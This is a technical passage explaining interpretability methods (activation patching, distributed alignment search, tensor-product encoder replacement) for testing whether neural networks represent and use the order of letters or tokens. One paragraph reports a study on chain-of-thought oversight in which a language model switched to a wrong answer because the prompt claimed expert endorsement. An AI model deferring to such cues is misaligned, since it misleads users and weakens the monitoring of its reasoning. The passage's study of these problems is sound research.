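2. Run the network on M Q Z C and record $m$ again. Suppose it is −6.
3. Repeat the run on M Q Z C, but overwrite part of the activations, such as the first 32 of the encoder's 64 numbers, with the saved ones. The rest of the network computes as usual.
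4. Record $m$ once more and calculate the share of the difference that the patch restored.

With $x$ for Q M Z C, $x'$ for M Q Z C and $h$ for the patched part, this share is

$$R = \frac{m(x';\, h \leftarrow h(x)) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}.$$

If the patch raises the readout from −6 to 3, $R$ is 9/12, or 0.75. At $R = 0$ the patch has no effect on the readout, and at $R = 1$ the readout is what it would have been for Q M Z C. $R$ is negative if the patch moves the readout away from its value for Q M Z C.

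Copying all 64 numbers always gives $R = 1$, so only patches to part of the vector can show where order is represented. In a transformer, researchers usually patch one token's vector at one layer, or the output of one attention head, one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel.

Copying activations by position between reordered inputs can change which letters the network receives as well as their order. For example, copying the first token's vector from the run on Q M Z C into the run on M Q Z C gives the network something like Q Q Z C, so any effect may be due to the letters. One solution is to patch only at positions where both lists have the same letter, such as the final C, whose vector in a causal transformer may contain information about the order of the letters before it. Another is to match vectors by letter instead of position, so that Q's vector from one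 run replaces Q's vector in the other.

The choice of lists also determines which order variable the patch tests. Swapping Q and M changes which of them comes first, but also which of them is next to Z. Reversing the whole list changes every precedence relation but keeps all neighbours and distances the same, so a change in neighbours or distances can't explain an effect.

### When both orderings give the same output

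The alphabetising network should output C M Q Z for both lists. If its output doesn't vary with order, then $m(x) = m(x')$ for any readout $m$ of that output, so the denominator of $R$ is zero and $R$ is undefined.

The numerator alone also provides little evidence. If the output is the same for both orderings, replacing the encoder's whole vector with the one from the other ordering can't change it. Replacing only part of the vector might, which would show that this part differs between the two orderings and affects the output. If nothing changes, order information may be absent from that part, unused, or used to reach an answer that is the same for every ordering. Patching explains differences in output, so it is least useful for models that seem to ignore order.

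Real networks are rarely exactly invariant, and a denominator close to zero is more misleading than one that is exactly zero. If the readout is 5.02 for one ordering and 5.00 for the other, a patch that shifts it by 0.01 appears to restore half of the difference, and an irrelevant disturbance of −0.06 gives $R = -3$. Some researchers clip $R$ to the range from 0 to 1, which makes such noise look like a real effect. If irrelevant patches produce 3 and −3 equally often, the clipped values are 1 and 0, so on average half of the difference appears restored.

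Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, encountered this problem with a different kind of cue. They studied questions on which a language model switched to a wrong answer because the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed it. In seven tests, they patched activations from runs without the claim into runs with it, and compared the restored share between these cases and controls. Only the initial scan found a higher share in the cases where the answer had switched, and the difference did not hold up in later tests. They warn that the two groups had different denominators and that clipping further limits the comparison.

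A researcher should therefore set a minimum denominator in advance and report the raw change in the readout along with $R$. If too few pairs of orderings pass the minimum, the researcher can obtain a larger difference in several ways, but each changes what the experiment can show.

The smallest change is to compare full output distributions instead of two letters. If $p_x$ is the output distribution on $x$, the restored share becomes $1 - \mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{patched}}, p_x) / \mathrm{JS}(p_{x'}, p_x)$. This can detect an order effect on the fourth letter that a readout based on the first letter would miss. But it shows only that order affects some probability, perhaps by too little to ever change an answer. If the distributions are also identical, the denominator is still zero.

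A researcher can also read out a later activation instead of the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) does this with Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier work had used the model's prediction as the readout and found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller used the feature's activation as the readout and found a chain of earlier features. Some in layer 0 respond to particular numbers, some in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and some in layer 2 to increasing sequences. Mueller labeled the features by inspecting them, and these labels suggest that order begins to matter between layers 1 and 2.

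This supports a claim about the later activation, not the output. In Mueller's example, a falling boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. A network that sorts letters may be similar, since the input order affects how the letters have to move but not where they end up. An effect on a later activation can therefore show that the network processes order even though its answers do not depend on the input order.

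Researchers can also give the model a task whose answer depends on order. A language model could read Q M Z C followed by "Which came first, Q or M?" instead of an instruction to alphabetise. If the instruction comes after the list, the causal mask guarantees that the letters' own vectors are the same in both tasks. A successful patch to them then shows that the vectors present during alphabetising contain order in a form the model can use, but not that the model uses it to alphabetise. If the instruction comes first, the vectors may differ between tasks, and the result is weaker evidence about the original task.

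Finally, the researcher can test sentences without cues that make order unnecessary. In "the chef cooked the meal", the words alone make it clear who did the cooking, so a model may give the same answer when "chef" and "meal" change places. In "the dog chased the cat", only the order identifies the chaser. If patching activations between orderings changes the answer on sentences like this one, the model uses order when the words alone don't determine the answer. It may still ignore order when they do, so the claim that it uses order applies only to inputs without such cues.

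### An order-free part of an order-dependent answer

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used patching to distinguish two ways of computing the same answer, one of which includes a step that does not depend on order. They trained language models to follow a series of rearrangements of objects and give the arrangement after each one. Some models worked with three objects and others with five.

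The result depends on the order of the moves. Starting from Q M Z, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives M Z Q. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives Z Q M. But one property of the result, its parity, does not depend on their order. Parity is even or odd according to the number of two-item swaps needed to produce a rearrangement. With $\epsilon = 0$ for even and 1 for odd, the parity of the result $s_t$ is

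$$\epsilon(s_t) = \sum_i \epsilon(a_i) \bmod 2,$$

where the $a_i$ are the moves. A sum is the same in any order, so a model can find the parity by counting odd moves. This rules out half of the possible arrangements and leaves three of six for three objects, or 60 of 120 for five.

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 moves, kept a tenth for analysis, and in most experiments fine-tuned a pretrained model, Pythia-160M. For patching, they paired each sequence with a copy that had a different first move. They ran the model on the altered sequence, replaced the vectors of all tokens up to a chosen point with those from the original run, and measured how much of the original output this restored. They repeated this at every layer to see how far information from the first move had travelled along the sequence.

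In one group of models, the replaced stretch had to grow roughly exponentially with depth to restore the original answer. This is consistent with each layer combining neighbouring blocks, first into pairs of moves, then into fours, eights and so on. About seven rounds would cover 100 moves. The pattern was the same whether or not the altered first move changed the parity of the result. These models apparently determined parity together with the rest of the arrangement, using a computation that depends on order throughout.

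In the other group, the same pattern appeared only when the two results had equal parity. When the parities differed, the effect of patching changed sharply around layers 3 to 5. Patching before those layers gave the model's prediction the original sequence's parity, while patching after them left it with the altered sequence's parity, even when the patch restored other information about the arrangement. So these models computed parity early and roughly in parallel, and computed the rest in stages.

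Probes and attention patterns supported this result. In the three-object models that computed parity early, a linear probe gave the right arrangement a probability of about one third around the second layer, as expected if it could read only the parity, which leaves three possible arrangements. In one of these models, the two attention heads most sensitive to parity favoured odd moves at 90% and 86% of the sequence lengths tested, whereas no head exceeded 4% in a model from the other group. On long sequences, models that computed parity early still got it right at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong, while the others began getting both wrong at the same length.

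Parity doesn't depend on the order of the inputs in either group of models, but only one group seems to compute it without using order. The models' outputs on sequences of ordinary length couldn't have shown this difference. A parity probe alone couldn't have shown it either, because the probe failed at every layer in some models of the other group, even though they output the correct arrangement, which determines the parity. Li and colleagues caution that a model must show these patterns if it uses the corresponding algorithm, but that the patterns don't prove it uses that algorithm.

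Finding the parity computation required altering a move instead of reordering the moves, because two orderings of the same moves always have the same parity. Patching between two orderings can therefore reveal only the order-dependent part of the computation. Positive evidence for an order-free computation requires patching between inputs whose items differ in a way that changes its result.

The algorithm also varied between training runs, sometimes when the runs differed only in the order of the training examples.

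### Redundant copies

Even when two orderings give very different outputs, patching can miss the activations responsible. Suppose a network stores in several places whether Q or M came first. The effect of patching one copy depends on how the decoder combines the copies and on the direction of the patch. In this table, 1 means the patch switches the output completely to the other list's output, and 0 means it has no effect.

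| When the decoder puts Q first | One copy from Q M Z C into M Q Z C | One copy from M Q Z C into Q M Z C |
|---|---|---|
| if at least one of two copies has Q first | 1 | 0 |
| only if both copies have Q first | 0 | 1 |
| in proportion to the average of two copies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| if at least two of three copies have Q first | 0 | 0 |

Patching in both directions, which Mueller recommends, finds the copies in the first three cases. It fails in the last case, where the majority of the copies determines the output, because changing one copy never changes the majority. Finding those copies requires patching two at once.

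Joint patches quickly become too numerous to try them all. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, which adds whichever component increases the effect most at each step. But with a majority of three, no copy has any effect by itself, so a greedy search has no reason to choose the right one first. Patching large groups, such as all heads in a layer, avoids this at the cost of a less precise location. (Resampling every activation outside a proposed mechanism takes the idea further.)

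It is unclear how often networks store information this way. Mueller notes that redundancy is common in trained networks, but that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous, fully interchangeable causes in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, as in the third row of the table, and a sensitive enough experiment can then detect the effect of each one.

### Components that compensate or take over

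Later parts of a network can also respond to a patch and cancel some of its effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach the remaining parts to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this self-repair occurs across model families and sizes, but that it is imperfect and noisy, and sometimes overcorrects.

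Imperfect repair makes an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the readout because Q came first. If a patch removes this contribution and later heads add 1.5 in response, the measured change is only 0.5. In a small or noisy experiment, that could be mistaken for no effect. Both works are mainly about disabling components, and a patch from another ordering may trigger less repair because it supplies activations that the network normally produces.

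Path patching can separate the head's contribution from the response to its removal. The researcher copies an activation but lets the change travel along only one route, holding everything else at its values from the unpatched run. When that route runs directly from the head to the output, later heads can't respond, and the measured change is the full 2. Path patching therefore captures a contribution that ordinary patching understates, but not how the network behaves when all its parts are free to respond.

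A different problem, which philosophers call preemption, arises when one cause prevents another from acting. In Mueller's example, two people throw rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks it, and the second would have broken it a moment later. In a language model, the plausibility of "the chef cooked the meal" might settle who did the cooking and suppress a component that reads word order. Patching that component would then change nothing, even though the component would decide the answer if the plausibility cue were missing. A researcher can find the suppressed component by disabling the one that carries the cue and patching again, or by using sentences without the cue.

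Preemption can also hide the component that normally produces the answer. If a backup takes over completely whenever the main component is disabled, the answer stays the same and neither component appears to matter. Patching the main component with its activations from another ordering may still reveal its role, because it stays active and keeps suppressing the backup but now carries the opposite order.

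### How little a known mechanism can restore

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak the result can be even when researchers already know where to look. The paper uses a well-studied task for GPT-2 small, in which the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified a circuit of attention heads for this task, and Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues patched seven of those heads together on 80 pairs of prompts.

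| Patched heads | Share of the difference restored |
|---|---|
| seven known heads | 0.117 |
| seven random heads | about 0.05 |
| all 12 heads in layer 7 | 0.169 |
| all 12 heads in layer 8 | 0.223 |
| all 12 heads in layer 9 | 0.294 |
| 30 heads chosen by the study's search tool | 0.409 |
| 30 random heads | 0.233 |

Chouman and colleagues say the figure for the seven heads is low because GPT-2 distributes the computation over many heads and layers. The seven are only part of the known circuit, which also includes backup heads and heads with other functions. Self-repair might lower the figure further, but the experiment doesn't test this. Someone who didn't know the circuit and counted only effects above 0.2 as evidence would have dismissed seven heads that belong to it.

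The opposite error is to assume that any patch with a considerable effect has located something specific. Patching thirty random heads restored 0.233, twice as much as patching the seven known heads, so a large patch can have a considerable effect without locating anything. A restored share is informative only when compared with patches of the same size to unrelated components.

Tests of order also need control patches that contain an unrelated change. To test whether some activations in the copying network encode that Q came before M, the researcher patches activations from M Q Z C into the run on Q M Z C. The control patch comes from Q M C Z. Both lists differ from Q M Z C by one swap of neighbouring letters, but only the first changes the order of Q and M. If both patches shift the readout for Q and M equally, the effect is probably a general disturbance. A clear difference still doesn't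 show which directions within the patched vector carry the order. Finding those requires swapping a learned subspace instead of whole activations.

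## Searching for an order variable with distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for directions in a network's activations that act as one variable in a hypothesised algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which may contribute to other variables too. Copying the values of whole neurons from one run into another can therefore miss a variable that is there.

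They illustrate this with a network of two neurons that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1, and does so when the neurons add up to more than 1.8. The neurons have the values 0.60 and 1.28 for the inputs 1 and 1, and −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs 0 and 1. If the first neuron stored the first input, copying its value from the run on 1 and 1 into the run on 0 and 1 would change the answer to "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The network still keeps its inputs apart, even though the swap fails, because its weights only rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. In coordinates rotated back by 20 degrees, each number equals one input, and swapping the first number changes the answer to "true". DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent.

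### One swap, step by step

Like activation patching, DAS needs an output that depends on order, so the alphabetising network won't do. Suppose instead that a recurrent network reads the word "first" or "last" and then four letters, including Q and M. It has to answer with whichever of Q and M came first or last, and its decoder works from a vector of 64 numbers. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a causal model, a small algorithm whose variables one can set by hand:

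- $V$ is 1 if Q comes before M and 0 otherwise.
- $W$ is 1 if the question is "first" and 0 if it is "last".
- The answer is Q if $V = W$ and M otherwise.

One swap then goes as follows.

1. Choose a base input, such as "last" with M Q Z C, and a source input, such as "first" with Q M Z C. The right answer to both is Q.
2. Work out what the causal model would answer on the base input if $V$ had its value from the source. Now $V = 1$ and $W = 0$, so the answer is M.
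3. Run the network on both inputs, save the vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$, and multiply each by a rotation matrix $R$.
4. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and let the decoder finish.
5. Check whether it answers M.

With $D$ for a diagonal matrix that has ones in its first $k$ places and zeros elsewhere, the vector that the decoder receives is

$$\hat h = R^\top \big( D R h_s + (I - D) R h_b \big).$$

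Training repeats the swap for many pairs and adjusts $R$ to raise the probability of the causal model's answer, while the network's weights stay fixed. Suppose $k = 1$ and the learned coordinate is about 2 when Q comes first and −2 when M comes first. The swap then changes the base vector's learned coordinate from −2 to 2 and leaves the other 63 coordinates unchanged, including any that record the word "last".

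Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, ideally on pairs that the training didn't use:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, \text{network's answer after swap } i = \text{causal model's answer after swap } i \,\big],$$

where a bracket counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

The choice of pairs determines what this number means. In the example, both runs give Q but the predicted answer is M, so a subspace that carries only the source's answer fails. Swapping all 64 coordinates also fails, because it brings in the source's question. If the two runs in every pair had the same question, a subspace that carries only the answer would score 100%, even if the vector held no separate record of order.

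The score of a swap that changes nothing also depends on the choice of pairs. It is 50% if Q and M have the same order in the base and the source in half of the pairs, and 0% if they have opposite orders in every pair. An IIA of 0.5 can therefore mean no effect in one experiment and a substantial effect in another, so a report should include the score of a random rotation for comparison.

### Why the score may be low

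If the best IIA is no higher than a random rotation's, the network may have no variable for whether Q precedes M. This result has at least five other possible explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Possible reason for a low IIA | Control |
|---|---|
| The network has no such variable | The same search on a network that must have it (a positive control) |
| It represents order through another variable | Causal models based on place from the left, place from the right or adjacency |
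| The subspace is too small | Larger values of $k$, or a learned $k$ |
| Training found a poor rotation | Several random starting rotations |
| The variable is somewhere else | Other layers and tokens, and several components together |
| The code isn't linear | A non-linear map, also tried on an untrained network |

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show how much the choice of causal model matters. They asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price lay between two bounds, and tested four causal models that each solve the task perfectly. Two of them, one with a variable for whether the price is above the lower bound and one with a variable for each bound, reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at or above Alpaca's own task accuracy of 0.85. The other two, one based on the midpoint between the bounds and one that stores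 both bounds as a single interval, peaked at an IIA of about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation.

The size of the subspace can also matter. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In its first layer of 16 neurons, an alignment with both comparisons reached 0.88 at the smallest subspace size and 1.00 at the largest. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, trying every size would take 1,024 searches. Wu and colleagues avoid this by learning the boundaries of the subspace together with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to swap, and training gradually pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

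Even with the right size, gradient descent can settle on a rotation that is only locally optimal. Both studies therefore ran each search from three random starts and reported the best result. Reporting the best is also right for a claim of absence, because a single alignment that works well on new data is enough to count against that claim. The report should state how many starts the search had.

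Finding the right site may be the hardest part. The example network could compare the order with the question as it reads and keep only the answer. DAS on its final vector would then score 50%, and the researcher would have to search the states partway through the list. In a transformer the right site can be very narrow. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS on GPT-2 with the same Mary-and-John task as the patching experiment on seven attention heads. They looked for an order variable, whether the repeated name (John) was the first of the two mentioned. These are the scores for a single direction at the last token, in the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output):

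| After layer (counting from 0) | IIA |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

Although the model solved 96% of the problems, a search that stopped at layer 6 or began at layer 10 would have found almost nothing. The variable is clearest in layer 8, but searching that layer one attention head at a time would have missed it, because each of the twelve heads scored about zero on its own. The two heads that earlier work had linked to the variable scored less than 0.20 together.

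A high IIA is ambiguous, because a subspace that passes the test for $V$ might hold either a single record of precedence or separate records of Q's place and M's place. Geiger and colleagues test for this by learning a second rotation inside the subspace. In the task with four objects, they could not extract the identity of the first object from the subspace for "the first two match" (IIA about 0.5). In a language task, a subspace that seemed to represent the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", actually contained the two words themselves (IIA 0.97 to 0.98). The difference doesn't matter for a claim that order is absent, because either kind of record would refute it.

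### Searching networks that have learned nothing

DAS may also construct a variable that the network doesn't have, because the rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Geiger and colleagues checked this by running the search on networks with random weights, which cannot solve the four-object task. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks, but it rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because the search had more random structure to exploit.

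They didn't repeat this check on their larger experiment, in which BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another after a single word has changed, for example from "taxi" to "car". The causal model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for the relation between the two words. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post from 2026, reports the missing check. Its author fine-tuned BERT again, searched layer 9 with 256 of 768 dimensions for each variable, and got these scores:

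| Network and target | IIA |
|---|---|
| trained BERT, correct causal model, three starts | 0.952, 0.892, 0.872 |
| random weights, 64, 128 or 256 dimensions | 0.360, 0.385, 0.393 |
| trained BERT, shuffled target answers | 0.507 |
| trained BERT, two random yes-or-no variables | 0.503 |

The search succeeded only with the learned weights and the correct causal model. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one person's replication on one model and one task, and even the best start scored below the original 1.00. The post also acknowledges that the false targets were easy to reject. Alpaca scored 0.72 on algorithms that were plausible but apparently wrong, which suggests that realistic alternatives can score above chance.

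The post describes the scores for random weights as below chance, but this may be due to how the metric is calculated. With all weights random, the F1 score on the task was 0.333. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets this score when two answers are equally common and their F1 scores are averaged. If the IIA figures are also averaged F1 scores, they are about what a network with a nearly constant output would get.

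Another result in the post deserves more caution than its author gives it. The author replaced the trained network's weights with random ones from the top down, repeating the search each time. With a random classifier and a random top layer, the task score fell to 0.333, but the IIA was still 0.682. The network no longer solved the task, so its output didn't properly use either variable. But the learned vectors below still contained the variables, and the search evidently found a rotation that steered the random layers above. The search can therefore reach an IIA of about 0.7 even when the network does not normally use the variable.

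### What a more flexible map can find

A rotation can only find variables that occupy a linear subspace, meaning a fixed set of directions. The obvious remedy is to replace it with a more flexible map that can bend the activation space, as long as the map is invertible so that the swapped vector can go back into the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this goes too far. If the map can take any shape, one can align any algorithm perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

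- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists. In the letter example, every input has its own vector, so an unrestricted map can set a chosen coordinate to 1 for inputs where Q comes first and 0 for those where M does. After the swap, the map only has to return a vector for which the network gives the required answer. The map itself therefore computes which letter comes first, and the network needs no precedence variable.

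The experiments suggest that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the four-object task with an invertible neural network as the map. With a rotation, the IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, as it had in the original study, but with the flexible map it was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights.

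They also tested Pythia models for an order variable, which records whether the names in sentences like those about Mary and John follow the pattern A B B or A B A. The right continuation depends on this pattern. Flexible maps perfectly aligned the algorithm that uses this variable with randomly initialised models of every size tested. The maps also aligned it, though less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a flexible map reached nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step zero.

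So a null result from DAS holds only for the class of maps searched. An invertible network may find precedence in the third layer even when no rotation does. The argument for ever stronger probes doesn't apply to DAS, because DAS is supposed to show that the network *uses* order. A flexible map can succeed even on a network that doesn't use order, so its success shows little more than that the activations differ.

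There are good reasons to restrict the class of maps to rotations. A layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can read a linear variable directly, while a variable encoded nonlinearly needs further processing first. The IIA of rotations also tracked the model's training better than that of more flexible maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, it rose roughly in step with accuracy, as one would expect if rotations find something the model has learned. The flexible maps also generalised poorly, with low IIA when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. The researcher could run the same check on the letter lists by holding out some of the letters around Q and M.

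None of this proves that networks store order linearly. Sutter and colleagues find the parallel with training suggestive but say they can't justify it formally, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Flexible maps may also miss information that is present. In the four-object task, Sutter and colleagues' map scored about 50% on the identity of the first object, although further experiments suggested that the activations contained it. They attribute the low score to the map's limited capacity.

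A sensible report would give the results for rotations first, then for increasingly flexible maps, and include the scores for each on an untrained network. If rotations find nothing but a modest non-linear map finds precedence in the trained network and not in the untrained one, the rotations probably failed because the trained network encodes order non-linearly. If the map does equally well on both networks, its success is not evidence for or against an order variable.

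### Can a successful swap be an illusion?

Although DAS searches only linear subspaces, the network may not normally use the subspace it finds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can create an effect by combining two unrelated directions. One, which they call disconnected, differs between the inputs but has no effect downstream. The other, which they call dormant, has the same value on both inputs but would change the output if it moved.

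Call the disconnected direction $u$ and the dormant one $d$, and suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. In the letter network, the value along $u$ might be 1 when Q comes first and −1 when M does, while the value along $d$ is always 0. DAS may settle on the direction halfway between them,

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(u + d).$$

Along $v$, the source Q M Z C has the value $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base M Q Z C has $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The swap therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = u + d$ to the base vector. The value along $u$ goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect, but the value along $d$ goes from 0 to 1, which changes the answer. The output changes as if the swap had changed an order variable, although in normal runs the order information in $u$ never affects the output.

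This would be a false alarm for someone who claims that a network contains order but doesn't use it. Makelov and colleagues report that in GPT-2, a direction inside one layer's multilayer perceptron (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this component contributed very little to the task. To detect such cases, they remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next weight matrix's output. If most of the effect disappears, they regard the original result as an illusion. They found a direction for the same variable in the residual stream that passed further tests, and they argue that such sites are less prone to the problem.

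In their reply, Wu and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal, but part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping the third number from a run with $x = 5$ into one with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along the remaining direction changes it only to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

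Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The suspicious direction had an IIA of at most 4.2%, in a model that solved 91.6% of the problems, so they think the search failed. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, the fractional drop in the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names. That measure can reach about 50% when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall for training a direction on a single pair of facts, because such a direction may only return the source's answer.

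The two sides agree that a swap can activate a normally inactive pathway, but disagree about whether that pathway is part of the network's causal structure. It may well be if the question is what the network *could* do under intervention. But the disuse claim is about what the network does on ordinary inputs, and there Makelov and colleagues' worry is justified. Their test can still reject good directions, so failing it is a reason to investigate further. The dispute matters less for failed searches, because dormant pathways make a high IIA easier to reach.

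### Swaps that produce unnatural activations

Later work treats dormant pathways as one instance of a wider problem. A swapped vector combines coordinates from two runs, and the network may never produce that combination itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, both on the disc's edge, gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that, with enough pairs, some swaps leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measured larger-than-normal distances in practice for three common methods, including the version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace.

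Whether an unnatural vector is a problem depends on the claim. Moving a vector in a direction that all later layers ignore doesn't affect a claim about the output. But an unnatural vector can switch on a unit that is silent for every natural input. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, an intervention changed the classification as intended, but in one of two cases it did so only through such a unit. In a slightly different context, the same altered vector led to a third class, which the experimenter would not have predicted and the network's normal behaviour gave no reason to expect.

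Unnatural activations can presumably lower the IIA as well. If a swap transfers the right variable but gives the decoder a vector unlike any in its training, the answer may be wrong for reasons unrelated to order. In an experiment with artificial data, alignments that produced vectors further from natural ones during training had lower IIA on new classes. Differences in this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that IIA.

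Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the training objective. In the letter example, the swap should produce a vector for "last" with Q before M, so the penalty would pull the swapped vector towards the average of the network's own vectors for that combination. In Alpaca, a small penalty brought the swapped vectors closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. They caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distances are smaller. A researcher who reports a failed search could still repeat it with the penalty and state how far the swapped vectors were from natural ones.

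### Explaining a failed alignment

A failed search is most informative when the researcher can say what the network does instead. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, did this for recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of tokens. A network must represent order to succeed at this task, so if a search found no order, the hypothesis or the method had to be at fault. They first expected each token to have its own linear subspace, and then proposed subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, but these did not explain how the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, succeeded.

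These networks turned out to mark position by size instead of direction. They learned a scaling factor for each place in the sequence, so the tokens form layers like those of an onion. In an idealised version, with $e_Q$ for the direction that stands for Q, the list Q M Z C might become

$$h = e_Q + 0.1\,e_M + 0.01\,e_Z + 0.001\,e_C.$$

The decoder can read off the largest component, subtract it and continue with the rest. But no fixed set of directions holds "the second letter", because M has the same direction in second place as in first. A search for a linear subspace that contains the second letter would fail even though the network stores the complete order. Networks with 128 or more units instead learned a separate subspace for each position. The encoders in the letter networks output only 64 numbers, so they might also store order by the size of the components, although they were trained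 differently.

The idealised formula also shows that a code can be non-linear for one order variable and nearly linear for another. If the letters' directions are perpendicular, the component of Q minus the component of M is positive exactly when Q comes before M. Swapping this coordinate between Q M Z C and M Q Z C exchanges the values 1 and 0.1 and produces the right vector. If the source is Z C M Q instead, the swap gives Q and M components of about 0.55 each, a vector that no list produces. The IIA for precedence would then be high for some pairs and low for others. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that the network has a weak precedence variable. Breaking the score down by the letters' places would reveal the pattern and suggest a code based on the size of the components.

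## Replacing or erasing order and checking that nothing changes

A search for order may fail only because the search was poor. In another kind of test, the researcher removes the order information from the activations, or replaces it with order information from other lists, and lets the network finish. The alphabetising network should still turn Q M Z C into C M Q Z if it doesn't use order, but should start making mistakes if it does. An unchanged output therefore supports the claim that the network doesn't use order, because the test could have contradicted it.

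These tests also suit the alphabetising network better than activation patching or DAS, because they don't need two orderings with different outputs. But an intervention that removes nothing would also leave the output unchanged, so the researcher has to show that it removed order. The claim that nothing changed needs an equivalence test.

### Replacing the encoder with a formula

DISCOVER, the method that McCoy and colleagues applied to the letter networks, replaces the whole encoder with a formula. Each letter has a vector $f$, called its filler, and each kind of place has a vector $r$, called its role. The formula for a list is

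$$\hat h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table of the products of each number in $f$ with each number in $r$. Both vectors have 20 numbers, so each letter in the list contributes a table of 400. The formula adds these tables up, and a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$ turn the total into 64 numbers. Training adjusts the fillers, the roles, $W$ and $b$ to bring $\hat h$ as close as possible to the encoder's vector $h$. McCoy and colleagues then gave $\hat h$ to the original decoder, without retraining it, and counted how many of 5,000 new lists produced a completely correct output.

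What the formula can express depends on the role scheme, the hypothesis about what marks each letter's place. They compared five:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional (letters to the left, letters to the right) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
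| Wickelroles (the two neighbours) | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

In the bag-of-words scheme every letter has the same role $r$, so

$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r = \Big(\sum_i f_i\Big) \otimes r.$$

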